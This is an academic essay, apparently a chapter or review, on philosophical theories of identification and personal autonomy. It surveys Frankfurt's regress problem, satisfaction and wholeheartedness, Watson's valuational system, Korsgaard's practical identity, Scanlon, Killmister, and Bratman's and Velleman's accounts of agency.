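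If the accountant gets what she wished for, she is curious about her files, wants that curiosity to move her, and feels no restlessness about this when she thinks about herself. She doesn't need a third-order desire, because her satisfaction is the absence of certain desires, and an absence doesn't need endorsing. Satisfaction stops the regress better than a decision does, because it involves no act that could turn out not to be her own.

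But people can lack any interest in change for many reasons. Suppose a colleague of hers works mainly out of fear that clients will complain. He used to wish that something better moved him. Now he wants the fear to move him, because it gets him through the day, and he has no inclination to change this. Perhaps he is too exhausted to wish for anything else, too depressed to imagine that another motive would be better, or so used to working this way that the question no longer occurs to him. In each case he has the endorsing desire and no restlessness about it, but it would be odd to conclude that the fear is more truly his own than it was when he minded it.

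Frankfurt partly anticipated this. He required that a satisfied person's lack of interest in change come from her understanding and evaluation of her own condition. This requirement excludes the man who is satisfied from habit, because he hasn't evaluated anything, and probably the exhausted man as well. It doesn't exclude the depressed man, who may have thought about his condition at length. His low mood shapes his evaluation, and the evaluation leaves him with no wish to change. Frankfurt could reply that such an evaluation doesn't count, but he would then have to say which evaluations do, and so far his theory has no standard for this.

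Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's satisfied person resembles his wanton, since neither wants to change the desires that move him. This slightly overstates the likeness, because the satisfied person wants a certain desire to be her will and the wanton has no such preference. The resemblance does hold one level up. If we look only for an absence of restlessness, it is hard to tell whether someone is content with her second-order volitions or indifferent to them, and Watson had asked about that indifference. Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but can't be sufficient, and that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied. Philosophers who agree have proposed conditions on the history of a person's desires.

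*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic to Frankfurt. It argues that critics who say his theory lacks normative foundations have tended to miss his aim, which was to describe how people avoid being passive in relation to the things they care about. This is a fair defence against anyone who wants a theory of identification to show that a person's desires are good. It helps less with the exhausted man, whose trouble is that he has become passive.

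### Wholeheartedness and the Rat Man

Frankfurt called this condition wholeheartedness and treated it as the health of the will. Its opposite is ambivalence, in which a person's higher-order desires conflict and she hasn't settled which side she is on. Frankfurt allowed that wholehearted people may still have conflicting desires, as long as they are fully resolved about which side they take.

In *Identification and Identity* (2001), reprinted in *Self to Self* (2020), Velleman asks why this ideal is so attractive. He suspects that it appeals to people for the wrong reason, namely that they fear some of their own feelings and would like to believe they can banish them.

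Velleman's main example is a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who desperately loved his father and also hated him. The man would do a thing and then undo it, or think a thought and then contradict it. Velleman points out that Freud traced the neurosis to the way the man *dealt* with his ambivalence, although Freud also called it a splitting of the personality, which seems to fit Frankfurt's view that ambivalence is a disease. The man acknowledged his love and disowned his hatred. He insisted that his thoughts of harm coming to his father were only "trains of thought" and not wishes, and he directed his hostility at himself and at Freud instead. He once spoke of a criminal act that he clearly remembered committing, though he did not recognize himself as its author.

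Velleman thinks the patient was ill because he had done something like what Frankfurt recommends as a cure. He kept his hatred apart from his other feelings, so his love never softened it. He would have done better to accept that he both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks this is common sense and doesn't depend on Freud's theories about childhood. Someone who is angry with a person she loves usually does better to let the anger mix with the affection than to declare that the anger isn't really hers.

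Velleman also has a theory of what people do when they "identify" with a motive in this defensive way. In ordinary speech, identifying with someone means spontaneously imagining being that person, so that it colours one's feelings about the real world. Jean-Paul Sartre described a café waiter who plays at being nothing but a waiter, as though he were a machine made up of his skills as a waiter. Velleman suggests that a frightened son may similarly imagine that he *is* his love for his parents, and so leave no room in himself for hatred. He thinks this may be why Frankfurt's description strikes readers as familiar, but he doesn't claim that Frankfurt meant this by identification.

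Frankfurt replied that the Rat Man repressed his hatred, which means hiding it from himself, whereas identification requires a person to face the desire he rejects. Velleman had already granted this difference. He doubts that expelling the hatred from the self would have been much healthier than expelling it from awareness, but he has little evidence for this. The Rat Man is one patient, as interpreted by one analyst, and he did not try the method Frankfurt recommends. Also, not every unwelcome desire resembles hatred of a parent. Watson's squash player, for example, seems to lose nothing by refusing to take his violent urge as an expression of himself.

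The charge counts most against the idea that a person can settle which feelings are her own by taking sides among them. If the Rat Man's hatred was part of him all along, disowning it didn't make it any less his. Frankfurt can reply that the hatred remained his in the literal sense, as he said of the unwilling addict's craving. But then Velleman can ask why the stronger sense of ownership should matter so much, if someone can disown a feeling in that sense to avoid learning what he feels.

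In the same period, Frankfurt was developing the idea that some motives belong to a person's essential nature because she can't help endorsing them. Velleman notes that she would presumably have to endorse this inability too, and the regress would threaten to return. He also doubts that people have such essences. Frankfurt had written that when Agamemnon was forced to choose between his daughter and his army, the person he had been no longer existed. Velleman answers that the legend would lose much of its power if the man Agamemnon's wife murdered were not the same man who had sacrificed his daughter.

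### Identification without wholeheartedness

If wholeheartedness is sometimes a defence, Frankfurt's theory might be better without it. Chen distinguishes *weak* identification, in which a person reflects on a desire and forms a second-order volition in favour of it, from *strong* identification, in which she does so wholeheartedly. Chen argues that weak identification is enough for a desire to be her own and for her to act freely, and that freedom and responsibility increase with the degree of identification.

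One of Chen's arguments concerns two dieters, Joe and Jones, who both judge that they shouldn't drink cola and both refuse it. Jones is content with his decision, while Joe loves cola, feels guilty and remains torn. Chen thinks Frankfurt would have to deny that Joe's refusal is free, which seems wrong, since Joe's effort shows where he stands. But Frankfurt may not have to deny it, because he allowed that a wholehearted person can have a strong opposing desire. He could count Joe as wholehearted if Joe is clear that he wants to act on his desire to diet.

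A case that Chen takes from the philosopher Robert Kane is more troublesome for Frankfurt. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone in an alley who needs help. She wants to stop and she wants to get to the meeting, and she identifies with both desires about equally. She stops without disowning her ambition, and she may be thinking about the meeting while she telephones for help. Yet she seems to have helped freely, and from a desire that was her own.

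Under this proposal, a person can own both of two conflicting desires, so identification no longer determines which one represents her. Frankfurt had introduced the notion to answer that question about the unwilling addict. Weak identification is also essentially Frankfurt's 1971 theory, so the regress objection applies to it fully. Chen recognizes this and suggests restricting how people form their second-order volitions. Eleonore Stump and Laura Ekstrom, for example, require that a person endorse a desire because she sees it as good.

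### Which problems the replies solve

Frankfurt had a good answer to the regress objection by 1987. In 1971 he only asserted that a "resounding" commitment ends the questions about higher-order desires, but his comparison with checking a sum explains why someone with no doubts may reasonably stop asking. This answer works only while nobody questions whether the decision to stop was really hers. His appeal to satisfaction avoids that weakness because it does not add another act or desire at the top of the series.

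Satisfaction is also Frankfurt's only promising answer to the problem of the starting point. A commitment or decision can itself be a person's own or alien to her, so if the hierarchy ends in one, we still have to explain what makes it hers. Satisfaction avoids this problem because it is an absence of restlessness, which is not the sort of thing that can be owned or alien. But this answer requires ownership to rest on something a person neither endorses nor owns, which the second premise of the regress argument rules out. A note in *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* credits the philosopher David Zimmerman with a reason to reject that premise. If people are part of nature and start life as infants, any autonomy they achieve must develop out of conditions that were not autonomous. So some desires may be a person's own even though the conditions that made them so were never up to her.

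None of the three replies solves the problem of authority. The exhausted man and the depressed man face no regress because they have stopped asking, but that gives us no reason to think their second-order volitions express what they stand for. The sum-checker comes closest to having authority, but she gets it from her evidence about the invoices, not from her decision to stop checking. If the same holds for desires, a person's higher-order desires would express what she stands for when they rest on reasons she accepts. Watson drew a similar conclusion and looked for the source of authority in a person's judgments about what is worth doing.

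## Authority from judgement: Watson and Korsgaard

Watson's alternative to Frankfurt's theory starts from an old disagreement about whether reason can produce desires. David Hume thought people can use reason to work out what is true, and so how to get what they want, but not what to want. Plato thought reason also produces desires of its own, because to judge a thing good is already to want it.

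Watson explains the difference between Hume and Plato in terms of decision theory, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value and weights it by its probability. Suppose the accountant can stay late to trace a discrepancy or go home. She values uncovering a fraud at 100, a fruitless search at 0 and an evening at home at 30, and she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of fraud. Staying is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is less than 30, so she goes home. Hume thinks reason supplies only the probability and the multiplication, while Plato thinks it also supplies the values. Watson thinks Plato was roughly right, and that otherwise we couldn't explain how someone can fail to do what he most wants.

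### Watson's two systems

For Watson, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations that lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that she held a value if she never felt any inclination to act on it. But they can differ, as when a squash player has an urge to hit his opponent but sees nothing good in doing it. That urge belongs only to his motivational system. An agent is free if she can act on her values and unfree if her own motives obstruct her.

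That urge passes in a moment, but Watson thinks people can be estranged from lasting desires too. He compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is good but a celibate life would fulfil him more, so he believes he is giving something up. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. He doesn't count them as even a weak reason to have sex, and he believes he loses nothing by abstaining. If they torment him, he has a reason to get rid of them, but a cold shower would serve that purpose as well as sex would.

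Watson admits that cases like the second man's may be rare, since even that man might have to grant that sex would be pleasant. More often, people see some good in what they desire but want it more than they think it deserves.

Watson doesn't set reason against the body, since people value eating partly because they get hungry. Most would feel they had lost something if a tasteless capsule fed them and removed their hunger. Desires other than appetites can also conflict with a person's values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may shrink from it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Her aversion comes with guilt and moral language, but Watson doesn't count it as one of her values, because she no longer judges that divorce would be wrong.

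This helps the man who wonders whether he wants to concentrate on his work only because his father despised idleness. He can settle the matter by asking whether the work is worth concentrating on, so he doesn't need a third-order desire.

Watson concedes that his distinction between valuing and desiring doesn't separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. A kleptomaniac and a man who has a third drink against his better judgment both act on desires that conflict with their values. To show that only the kleptomaniac is unfree, Watson would have to show that the kleptomaniac, unlike the drinker, couldn't have acted on his values, and the distinction doesn't establish that.

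### Deciding what to do before deciding what to want

Watson's two systems fit his point against Frankfurt that people usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which desire should move them. Suppose a man hears that his neighbour has broken her hip. He has never wanted to do her shopping, but he considers what would help, decides that shopping for her is worth doing, and comes to want to do it. He may also want this desire to prevail over his desire to stay in and watch the football. That would be a second-order volition, but he would have it for the same reason he goes to the shop, which is that she can't carry the bags. His desire to help gets its special standing from his judgment and doesn't need a higher desire to provide it.

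The accountant's question, by contrast, is about her desires from the start, because she wants to be curious about her files. Watson can allow for this, since he claims only that practical questions are *generally* about actions first. On his theory, her wish has authority if she judges that curiosity about audits is worth having. But then she already has the value and only needs to bring her motives into line with it. Many people who say they want to change their values may be in this position.

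### Whether anyone can step back from all her values

Watson argues that a person cannot disown all her values at once. She can disown a craving and still have it, but she stops holding a value once she sincerely rejects it. To reject it, she must judge it by other values that she keeps. If she gave up every judgment about what is good or worth doing, she would have no point of view from which to act, and Watson thinks she would lose her identity as an agent.

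Basing authority on judgement deals with part of the regress of endorsement. Judging something good is already a way of endorsing it, so a value doesn't need a higher-order attitude to endorse it.

Watson's argument rules out replacing all one's values in a single step, but it doesn't show that any particular value is beyond question, so someone could still replace them all gradually. For example, a woman raised in a strict church might reject its rule on divorce because of its teaching on mercy, and later reject parts of that teaching because of a concern for justice that she acquired in the meantime. By sixty she might have none of the values she had at twenty.

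It also doesn't explain why a person's present standpoint deserves authority. Frankfurt could say that people can oppose a desire only from the standpoint of another desire, but Watson wouldn't accept that this gives the other desire any special standing. Watson's theory depends on the further claim that judgments about what is good differ in kind from desires.

Someone else may have instilled a person's values. In his 1982 introduction to *Free Will*, Watson objected that the conditioned citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have the second-order volitions that Frankfurt's theory requires. He conceded in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own theory. For example, a man whose family taught him to despise foreigners may now judge that they deserve contempt. His contempt then belongs to his valuational system, and his other values may give him no grounds for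 rejecting it.

### Korsgaard on reasons and practical identity

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks what makes anything a reason. In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992, she argues that other animals act on their desires, while human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. A person who asks this can't act until she has an answer. Korsgaard thinks that calling a desire a reason means saying that it survives this scrutiny.

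One of Korsgaard's examples shows how the questions can multiply. A lawyer's rich client has died, leaving his fortune to medical research, but the lawyer finds a later will that leaves it to a worthless nephew. She could easily suppress the later will. The thought disgusts her, but she believes, following Hume, that people disapprove of injustice only because it usually does harm. Suppressing this will would do good, so she sets her disgust aside. Korsgaard then asks why the lawyer should care about doing good. The lawyer's wish to be useful is just another inclination, and she can ask whether it gives her a reason too.

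Korsgaard looks for a stopping place in Immanuel Kant's account of the will. A person who chooses for a reason must act on some principle. If something outside her will imposed that principle, her will would not be free, so she must give the principle to herself. Kant's categorical imperative requires only that she could will her principle as a law. Korsgaard thinks this leaves open whose interests the law takes into account. Someone could treat each passing desire as a reason, consider her own interests over a lifetime, or consider everyone's interests.

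For Korsgaard, the choice depends on a person's practical identity, a "description under which you value yourself". Most people have several, such as being a mother, a Catholic, a psychiatrist and somebody's friend. Each gives them reasons and rules out certain actions. Being a psychiatrist, for example, already includes an obligation not to repeat what patients say. If an action would destroy an identity that a person could not bear to live without, Korsgaard thinks the obligation not to do it is unconditional.

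Korsgaard concludes that no human being could be one of Frankfurt's wantons. She argues that someone who always follows the desire of the moment must be treating that desire as a reason, and she counts his commitment to this principle as a second-order volition. This is plausible for an addict who has asked himself whether to take the drug, but less so for a smoker who has never thought about her smoking, because never asking whether to smoke is different from adopting a principle that answers the question.

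### The step to valuing one's own humanity

Most practical identities are optional. An accountant can leave her profession, so she can ask why being an accountant should give her any reasons. Korsgaard answers that people need *some* practical identity, because without one they would have no reasons and couldn't act. They need one because they are human, which for Korsgaard means they are animals that reflect. She argues that anyone who sees this must treat their own humanity as an identity that matters.

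In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) sets out one version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To act, a person must be able to treat some impulse as a reason.
2. She can treat an impulse as a reason only if it fits one of her practical identities.
3. She can have a particular practical identity only if she also has humanity as a practical identity.
4. She can have humanity as a practical identity only if she values her own humanity.
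5. So anyone who acts must value her own humanity.

Korsgaard's conclusion is about what people who act must value. She doesn't claim that human beings matter from the point of view of the universe. She compares value to the colours a person sees, which nobody could find by opening his skull. She needs a separate argument to show that people must value *other* people's humanity.

The main problem is the step from needing humanity in order to value things to valuing humanity itself. Just as a mint produces coins without being a coin, a woman may accept that nothing would matter to her if she weren't a reflective animal, yet not think that being one is valuable. The philosopher John Skorupski, whom Stern discusses, asks why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if humanity were worthless. The accountant thinks audits are worth doing because they protect pensioners' savings, and she can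 think this without having any opinion about the worth of her own power to choose.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) gives up the general claim that whatever makes value possible must itself be valuable. She argues instead that valuing people consists in treating what they choose or care about as worth pursuing, so if you pursue your own interests "for no further reason than that they are your interests", you are already valuing yourself.

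This works for someone who orders a dessert because she fancies it, but less well for the accountant, who would say that she protects the savings for the pensioners' sake. Scanlon (2002) makes a similar point about love in *Reasons and Passions*. Frankfurt had suggested that anyone who betrays a person he loves also betrays himself. Scanlon answers that the thought of betraying *the other person* is the devastating one, and that thoughts about one's own integrity are secondary and a little self-centred.

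Korsgaard would reply that the pensioners' welfare can't be valuable in itself, because all value comes from creatures who value things. Her last step therefore depends on her argument against realism, the view that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks of them. Someone who accepts realism can end the chain of reasons with the pensioners' welfare.

If the argument succeeds, everyone who acts has at least one value she cannot give up while she continues to act. But such a value may not show which of her desires count as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises this difficulty about the desire to govern oneself, which may be the only attitude that nobody can disown. If that desire is behind everything a person does, it is also behind the actions she disowns. Similarly, on Korsgaard's account, the unwilling addict values his humanity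 both when he resists the drug and when he takes it. Korsgaard could say that taking the drug violates this value, but she would then have to explain what the value requires, and in the lectures she says little about what people's obligations are.

### Scanlon on desires as apparent reasons

Frankfurt thought that a person could reject a jealous desire so completely that it became an outlaw. Scanlon doubts that Frankfurt's view of desire allows for this. In his later work, Frankfurt wrote that passions such as jealousy move people by "sheer brute force" and make no claims on them. If so, fear can conflict with a wish to act loyally only as the tide can conflict with a sailor's wish to reach the harbour, by slowing him down. A person could no more overrule the fear than the sailor could overrule the tide.

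Scanlon thinks most desires do make claims, because part of desiring something is having some feature of it *seem* to be a reason. He imagines a teacher casting a school play who hates one pupil's father and can't bear to think how pleased the man would be to see his daughter in a leading role. The teacher judges that this is no reason to deny her the part, but whenever he thinks of the play, the father's pleasure still seems to him to be one. His judgment can overrule this desire because the two conflict over whether the father's pleasure is a reason to deny her the part.

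Scanlon had long assumed that Frankfurt's unwilling addict keeps thinking how good the drug would feel, and that this keeps seeming to him a reason to take it, although he judges that it isn't a good reason. Rereading Frankfurt, he decided that Frankfurt probably meant an addict who feels a strong urge but sees no reason at all to take the drug. Scanlon accepts that such an addict could exist but thinks he would be much less common.

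If Scanlon is right, he answers the problem of authority better than Frankfurt does. A considered judgment corrects a desire much as a second look at a distant figure corrects a first impression. A second-order desire doesn't correct a first-order desire in this sense, since it is only a desire about that desire.

But overruling a desire doesn't make it any less a person's own. Scanlon describes a husband who firmly believes his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans. He has to remind himself to go back and consider them. His wife might be grateful for the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make it. Scanlon thinks the husband's spontaneous reactions are as much a part of him as his judgments. This fits Velleman's view that the Rat Man's hatred remained his own.

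Scanlon applies this even to attitudes that someone else has implanted. If a neuroscientist made a man feel a moment's hatred by stimulating his brain, we would learn nothing about his character. If she altered him so that he hated certain people from then on, Scanlon thinks he would have become a morally worse person, even if he disapproved of the hatred. On this view, we can judge the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* by the values they have, however they got them. This answers the worry about indoctrination only for moral appraisal, since we may still doubt that they govern themselves.

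Scanlon also distinguishes having authority over one's desires from being free to choose one's judgments. A passenger who considers jumping out of a moving car will judge that the likelihood of broken bones is a reason not to. This judgment is fully her own, but she couldn't have decided otherwise, because the reason is so obvious. If a person's deepest values are judgments of this kind, they may be entirely her own even though she can't change them at will.

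### People who embrace what they judge worse

If a person's judgment determines where she stands, she should be less fully behind an action she judges worse than an available alternative. The encyclopedia entry describes a possible counterexample. A woman concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but she can't recognize herself in doing so. If she keeps the child, she acts against her judgment without seeming to defy anything deep in herself.

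Knobe's findings about the true self are a reason for caution here, because readers who approve of keeping the child may conclude too quickly that this is what the woman really stands for.

Watson himself came to doubt his theory. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he wrote that he had been too rationalistic and had confused valuing a thing with judging it good. A person may wholeheartedly do something because it is fun or thrilling, even if it is neither admirable nor what he thinks best. Suppose a father of three judges that he ought to sell his motorcycle but still rides it every weekend. He loves it and feels no regret, though he wouldn't try to defend the choice. Nothing is overpowering him, and it would be strange to say that the riding isn't really his.

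Conversely, someone can judge a thing valuable and not care about it. This weakens Watson's earlier answer to the regress, which assumed that judging something good is already a way of endorsing it. If a person can be alienated from her own judgments, we have to ask what makes a judgment hers, just as Watson asked what makes a second-order desire hers.

In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister describes people who criticize some of their own desires but still treat them as reasons to act. Her model is the neurotic character Woody Allen plays in his films. In *Manhattan*, Isaac desires a seventeen-year-old schoolgirl. On Killmister's reading, he knows that his desire is unreasonable and treats this as an additional reason to pursue her, because he thinks of himself as the kind of man who has such desires. In a more everyday example, Sally is afraid of flying. She knows that planes are safer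 than the car she drives every day, but she sees the fear as part of who she is and drives to her holiday out of loyalty to it.

Killmister explains these cases by distinguishing two kinds of endorsement. A person can endorse an attitude as reasonable, which means only that it doesn't fall short of whatever standard she applies to it. She can also endorse it as a reason for action. Sally endorses her fear only in the second way. Someone else might do the same with an odd craving, indulging it out of detached curiosity or as a punishment, like Leontius in Plato's *Republic*, who gives in to his desire to look at corpses while cursing his own eyes.

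The distinction also separates Frankfurt's unwilling addicts into two kinds. One may think her desire for the drug is reasonable, because the drug is pleasant, but judge that her health and job matter more. Another may think that the desire is unreasonable and that it gives her no reason to take the drug. If both take the drug, Killmister considers the second less autonomous, because she acts on a desire that she has rejected in two ways.

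Killmister's argument requires that people can keep attitudes they consider unreasonable. As evidence, she cites a museum exhibit in which visitors drink from a fountain built into a clean, unused toilet bowl. They say that there is nothing disgusting about it but feel disgusted anyway. Killmister thinks such attitudes reduce people's autonomy even if they never act on them, because governing oneself includes shaping what one is like. This seems too strict, since a visitor who shudders, laughs and drinks the water has lost little control over herself.

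Watson's original theory can accommodate Sally's case better than the motorcyclist's. Because she values being true to her fears, she judges that she should drive, all things considered. Her valuational system therefore supports driving, even though she criticizes the fear behind it. The motorcyclist makes no such judgment in favor of his action.

Gorman, in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, proposes a weaker requirement that the motorcyclist could meet. An action is attributable to someone in the way responsibility requires only if the process that leads to it disposes her to approve, on reflection and at least slightly, of being moved by the motive she acts on. The motorcyclist probably does approve, since he is glad that he still loves riding. But he would also approve of being moved by concern for his children if he sold the motorcycle. Minimal approval can explain why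 either action would be his own, but it doesn't show which motive represents what he most fundamentally values.

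## Authority from plans and self-understanding: Bratman and Velleman

Frankfurt located a person's standpoint in her second-order volitions, and Watson located it in her judgments about what is good. Both faced the question of what made those attitudes hers, since people can feel estranged from a wish or a judgment much as they can from a craving. Michael Bratman and David Velleman answer by looking at what an attitude does. They argue that an attitude "speaks for" a person if it does the job that she does in governing her actions. When such an attitude guides her action, she counts as guiding that action, and no further attitude has to endorse the one that guides her.

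Neither philosopher wants to explain this job by imagining what Bratman calls "a little person in the head" who inspects the person's desires and picks one. We would then have to explain how the little person governs herself.

### How plans tie a life together

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman starts from the facts that adult human beings reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and think of themselves as agents who start projects and finish them later. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes what plans do. For example, a woman who decides in spring to take a law degree has settled that question and needn't reopen it every morning. Her plan also gives her new problems, such as how to pay the fees, and rules out some options, such as a job abroad in September. In October she thinks of herself as carrying out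 what she decided in spring.

Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke hold that psychological links such as memory make someone the same person over time. Bratman includes the links between earlier and later plans. He compares a person carrying out a plan to several people acting together. Someone who decides in the morning how to handle an evening interview expects to act through the intention she will have by then, and in the evening she means to follow through on the morning's decision. The comparison is imperfect because nothing she does in the evening can affect the morning. Bratman thinks a closer parallel is several generations building a cathedral, each continuing the work of people it never met.

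A policy is a plan for a recurring kind of situation. Bratman's theory depends on self-governing policies, the policies a person has about which of their desires to treat as reasons and how much weight to give them. Like a second-order volition, such a policy is about one's own desires. But it is a kind of intention, and intentions ought to fit together, whereas people can rationally have desires that they know they can't satisfy together. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, traces the role of policies in Bratman's theory to rational demands of this kind.

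### A policy of giving anger no weight

Suppose the accountant has a policy of giving anger no weight in her decisions. A junior colleague who corrected her rudely in front of a client has applied for promotion, and she must decide whether to recommend him. She counts his accurate work as 6 points in his favour and his missed deadlines as 4 points against. She would also love to get even with him. Counting this desire would add another 5 points against, making the total 6 − 4 − 5 = −3, and she would not recommend him. Under her policy the desire counts for nothing, so the total is +2 and she recommends him.

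The policy only stops her from treating "this would get even with him" as a justification for anything. She can still be angry, and she can still consider his rudeness, which might matter if he were going to deal with clients.

She could instead have protected the decision by handing it to someone else because she didn't trust herself. Bratman would compare this to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the sirens. Ulysses managed himself successfully, but he wasn't governing himself while the sirens sang, because the ropes were holding him back.

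A critic can ask what makes the policy hers. On Frankfurt's original theory, she would need a third-order desire in favour of it. Bratman answers that the policy guided her when a client insulted her in March, guides her now, and will guide her when she writes next year's appraisals. It connects these decisions, and such connections help to make her one person leading one life. That is why she counts as deciding for herself when the policy settles what counts as a reason. This role is meant to stop the regress at the policy, without her having to approve of it from a higher level.

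Bratman adds that she must be satisfied with the policy, which means roughly that no other policy of hers undermines it. If she also had a policy of never letting an insult go unpunished, neither policy would establish where she stands. Franklin examines this condition in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time* (2016). Bratman also lets some ideals play the same role as policies. Someone with an ideal of good citizenship may give extra weight to desires that serve it, even if she has never formed an intention to do so.

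### The Platonic challenge

The accountant presumably gives anger no weight because she thinks it is a poor guide to who deserves promotion. If so, the authority may belong to her judgment, and her policy may only carry it out. Bratman calls this the Platonic challenge, and it would lead back to Watson's valuational system.

Bratman accepts that a person's judgments about what is good normally shape her policies, and that something would be wrong with her if her policies regularly had nothing to do with those judgments. But he points out that such judgments often don't determine which policy to adopt. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. As Bratman tells it, the young man sees value in both and has no common measure for comparing them. He still has to decide what to do, even though further judgment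 won't help him.

The weights people give to their reasons can be open in the same way. Two managers may agree that candour and kindness are both good, but one has a policy of putting candour first in appraisals and the other puts kindness first. Each policy shows something about where the manager stands that her judgments don't, and neither manager has to think the other is mistaken.

This is a good answer for cases where a person's judgment doesn't settle what to do. It is less helpful for the accountant, who already judges that spite is no reason to block a promotion. Watson could say that her policy has authority only because her judgment does, and that policies settle what judgment leaves open.

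Bratman's discussion of temptation raises a further problem for Watson. A woman resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to have several, and that she will regret it the next day if she does. If her judgment at the time always determined where she stood, sticking to one drink would be a failure of self-government. Yet most people regard this sort of willpower as a model of self-government.

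Bratman looks for something else she cares about that would favour the morning's resolution, rather than claiming that it simply outranks the evening's judgment. A liking for steadfastness would favour it, but he thinks this is only a concern for mental tidiness. A wish to redeem earlier sacrifices would too, but she may not have made any yet. He settles on a concern with governing one's own life over time. If this matters enough to her, it combines with the resolution to change her standpoint at the party, and her judgment about the drinks can then change too. Bratman thinks people judge what is best in light of what matters to them, and that their standpoint, which includes their plans, shapes what matters to them. Plans can therefore influence judgments, as well as the other way round. He concedes that on some evenings other things will matter more to her and the resolution will not prevail.

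Watson could reply that a concern with governing one's own life looks very like a value, so perhaps the woman's first judgment at the party was just incomplete. Even then, what she now has most reason to do depends partly on what she decided that morning, and a theory based only on her judgments about drinking leaves that decision out.

### Velleman and the motive behind deliberation

Bratman ends the regress with an attitude that a person could give up, whereas Velleman looks for one that she must keep as long as she is deciding what to do. Velleman also suspected that Frankfurt's wholeheartedness appeals to people as a defence against their own feelings.

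Velleman began from a puzzle about the usual explanation of action, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. The person seems to do nothing in this story, and is only the place where it happens. *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of the problem, from a 1992 paper, as that of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". In the same paper he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. Afterwards he realizes that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had caused his sharp words. His desires caused his decision, which caused his words, but he feels that his resentment was speaking, not him.

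Velleman asks what was missing. He thinks that when people take full part in what they do, they consider their motives as possible reasons and add their own force to whichever gives the best reason. Something in the mind must do this, and it can't be a desire that the person can inspect and reject, because she would then be inspecting it from some other standpoint. He concludes that it is the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which drives deliberation itself. If the accountant's wish to get even is stronger than her wish to be fair, this desire can add its force to her wish to be fair, so that the two together outweigh her wish to get even. People experience this as overcoming a strong desire by their own effort.

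The desire to act for reasons needs no endorsement because a person can't evaluate it without being moved by it. Suppose the accountant asks whether she should go on being moved by reasons. She is asking whether she has good reason to, and if she weighs the considerations and acts on the result, the same desire moves her again. Even if she found excellent reasons to get rid of the desire, and did so for those reasons, she would be acting from it until it was gone. She can escape it only when she stops deliberating, as she does when she falls asleep.

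So far the motive has very little content. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996), Velleman compares a desire merely to do "whatever reasons support" to an instruction to hunt for "the quarry". A hunter can't follow the instruction until he knows whether the quarry is a fox or a deer. Likewise, a person can't act for reasons as such unless she can recognize one.

In much of his work, Velleman traces this authority to a drive to make sense of oneself. On this view, people want to understand what they are doing while they do it, and a reason for an action is a consideration that would make the action intelligible. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why he came will usually stand still until he remembers. He could satisfy several desires there, but nothing he might do would make sense as a continuation of what he was doing.

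Velleman also thinks a person's picture of herself is partly self-fulfilling. Thinking of oneself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make it true. If the accountant thinks of herself as fair, recommending her colleague makes sense to her, and blocking him out of spite would be hard to fit with how she sees herself. Her drive to make sense of herself therefore favours recommending him, even if she has no policy about anger.

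### Whether doing the job is enough for ownership

A policy can organize a person's life and still feel alien to him. Imagine a man who grew up in a family where nobody asked for help. For thirty years he has refused to treat his own need for help as a reason to ask for it. This policy has shaped how he works, how he has dealt with illness and which friends he has kept, so it ties his life together as thoroughly as any policy could. At fifty, it begins to feel like something his parents implanted in him. It still organizes his life as much as before, but it would be strange to tell him that it represents where he stands because it has organized his life for so long.

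Bratman can reply that the man is no longer satisfied with the policy. This works if he has formed another policy that conflicts with it, such as a resolution to accept offers of help. But he may only feel resentment, which isn't a policy. If Bratman says instead that any resentment deprives a policy of authority, he will also have to deny authority to the policies of people who keep a difficult promise and mildly resent it. Franklin similarly argues against Frankfurt that people can determine their own actions even while restless or dissatisfied.

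Franklin also attacks the idea that an attitude gains authority by connecting a person's life over time. The unwilling addict's craving lasts from week to week and leads him to do later what he wanted to do earlier. It therefore creates the kind of psychological links over time that Locke's followers care about, yet the addict is alienated from it. Someone might answer that the addict's mind as a whole has this authority, but the craving on its own does not. Franklin replies that Bratman gives authority to particular attitudes, and a whole mind isn't an attitude.

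A better reply is that plans connect a life by referring back to earlier decisions and forward to later ones, whereas a craving merely persists. But Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that an unwilling addict who plans can have stable intentions even though what he does isn't attributable to him in the full sense. Such a man might put money aside on payday, arrange his shifts around his dealer's hours and keep a spare supply for holidays. These plans refer back and forward in the same way, but he wishes he were free of them.

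Bratman can still distinguish these plans from a self-governing policy. The addict plans how to get the drug, but he may have no policy of treating his craving as a reason, and may even have a policy against it. This answer seems right, but it changes the theory. The policy against the craving now has more authority than his other plans because it concerns what counts as a reason, and no longer just because it connects his actions at different times. An attitude about what counts as a reason is close to what Watson meant by a judgment.

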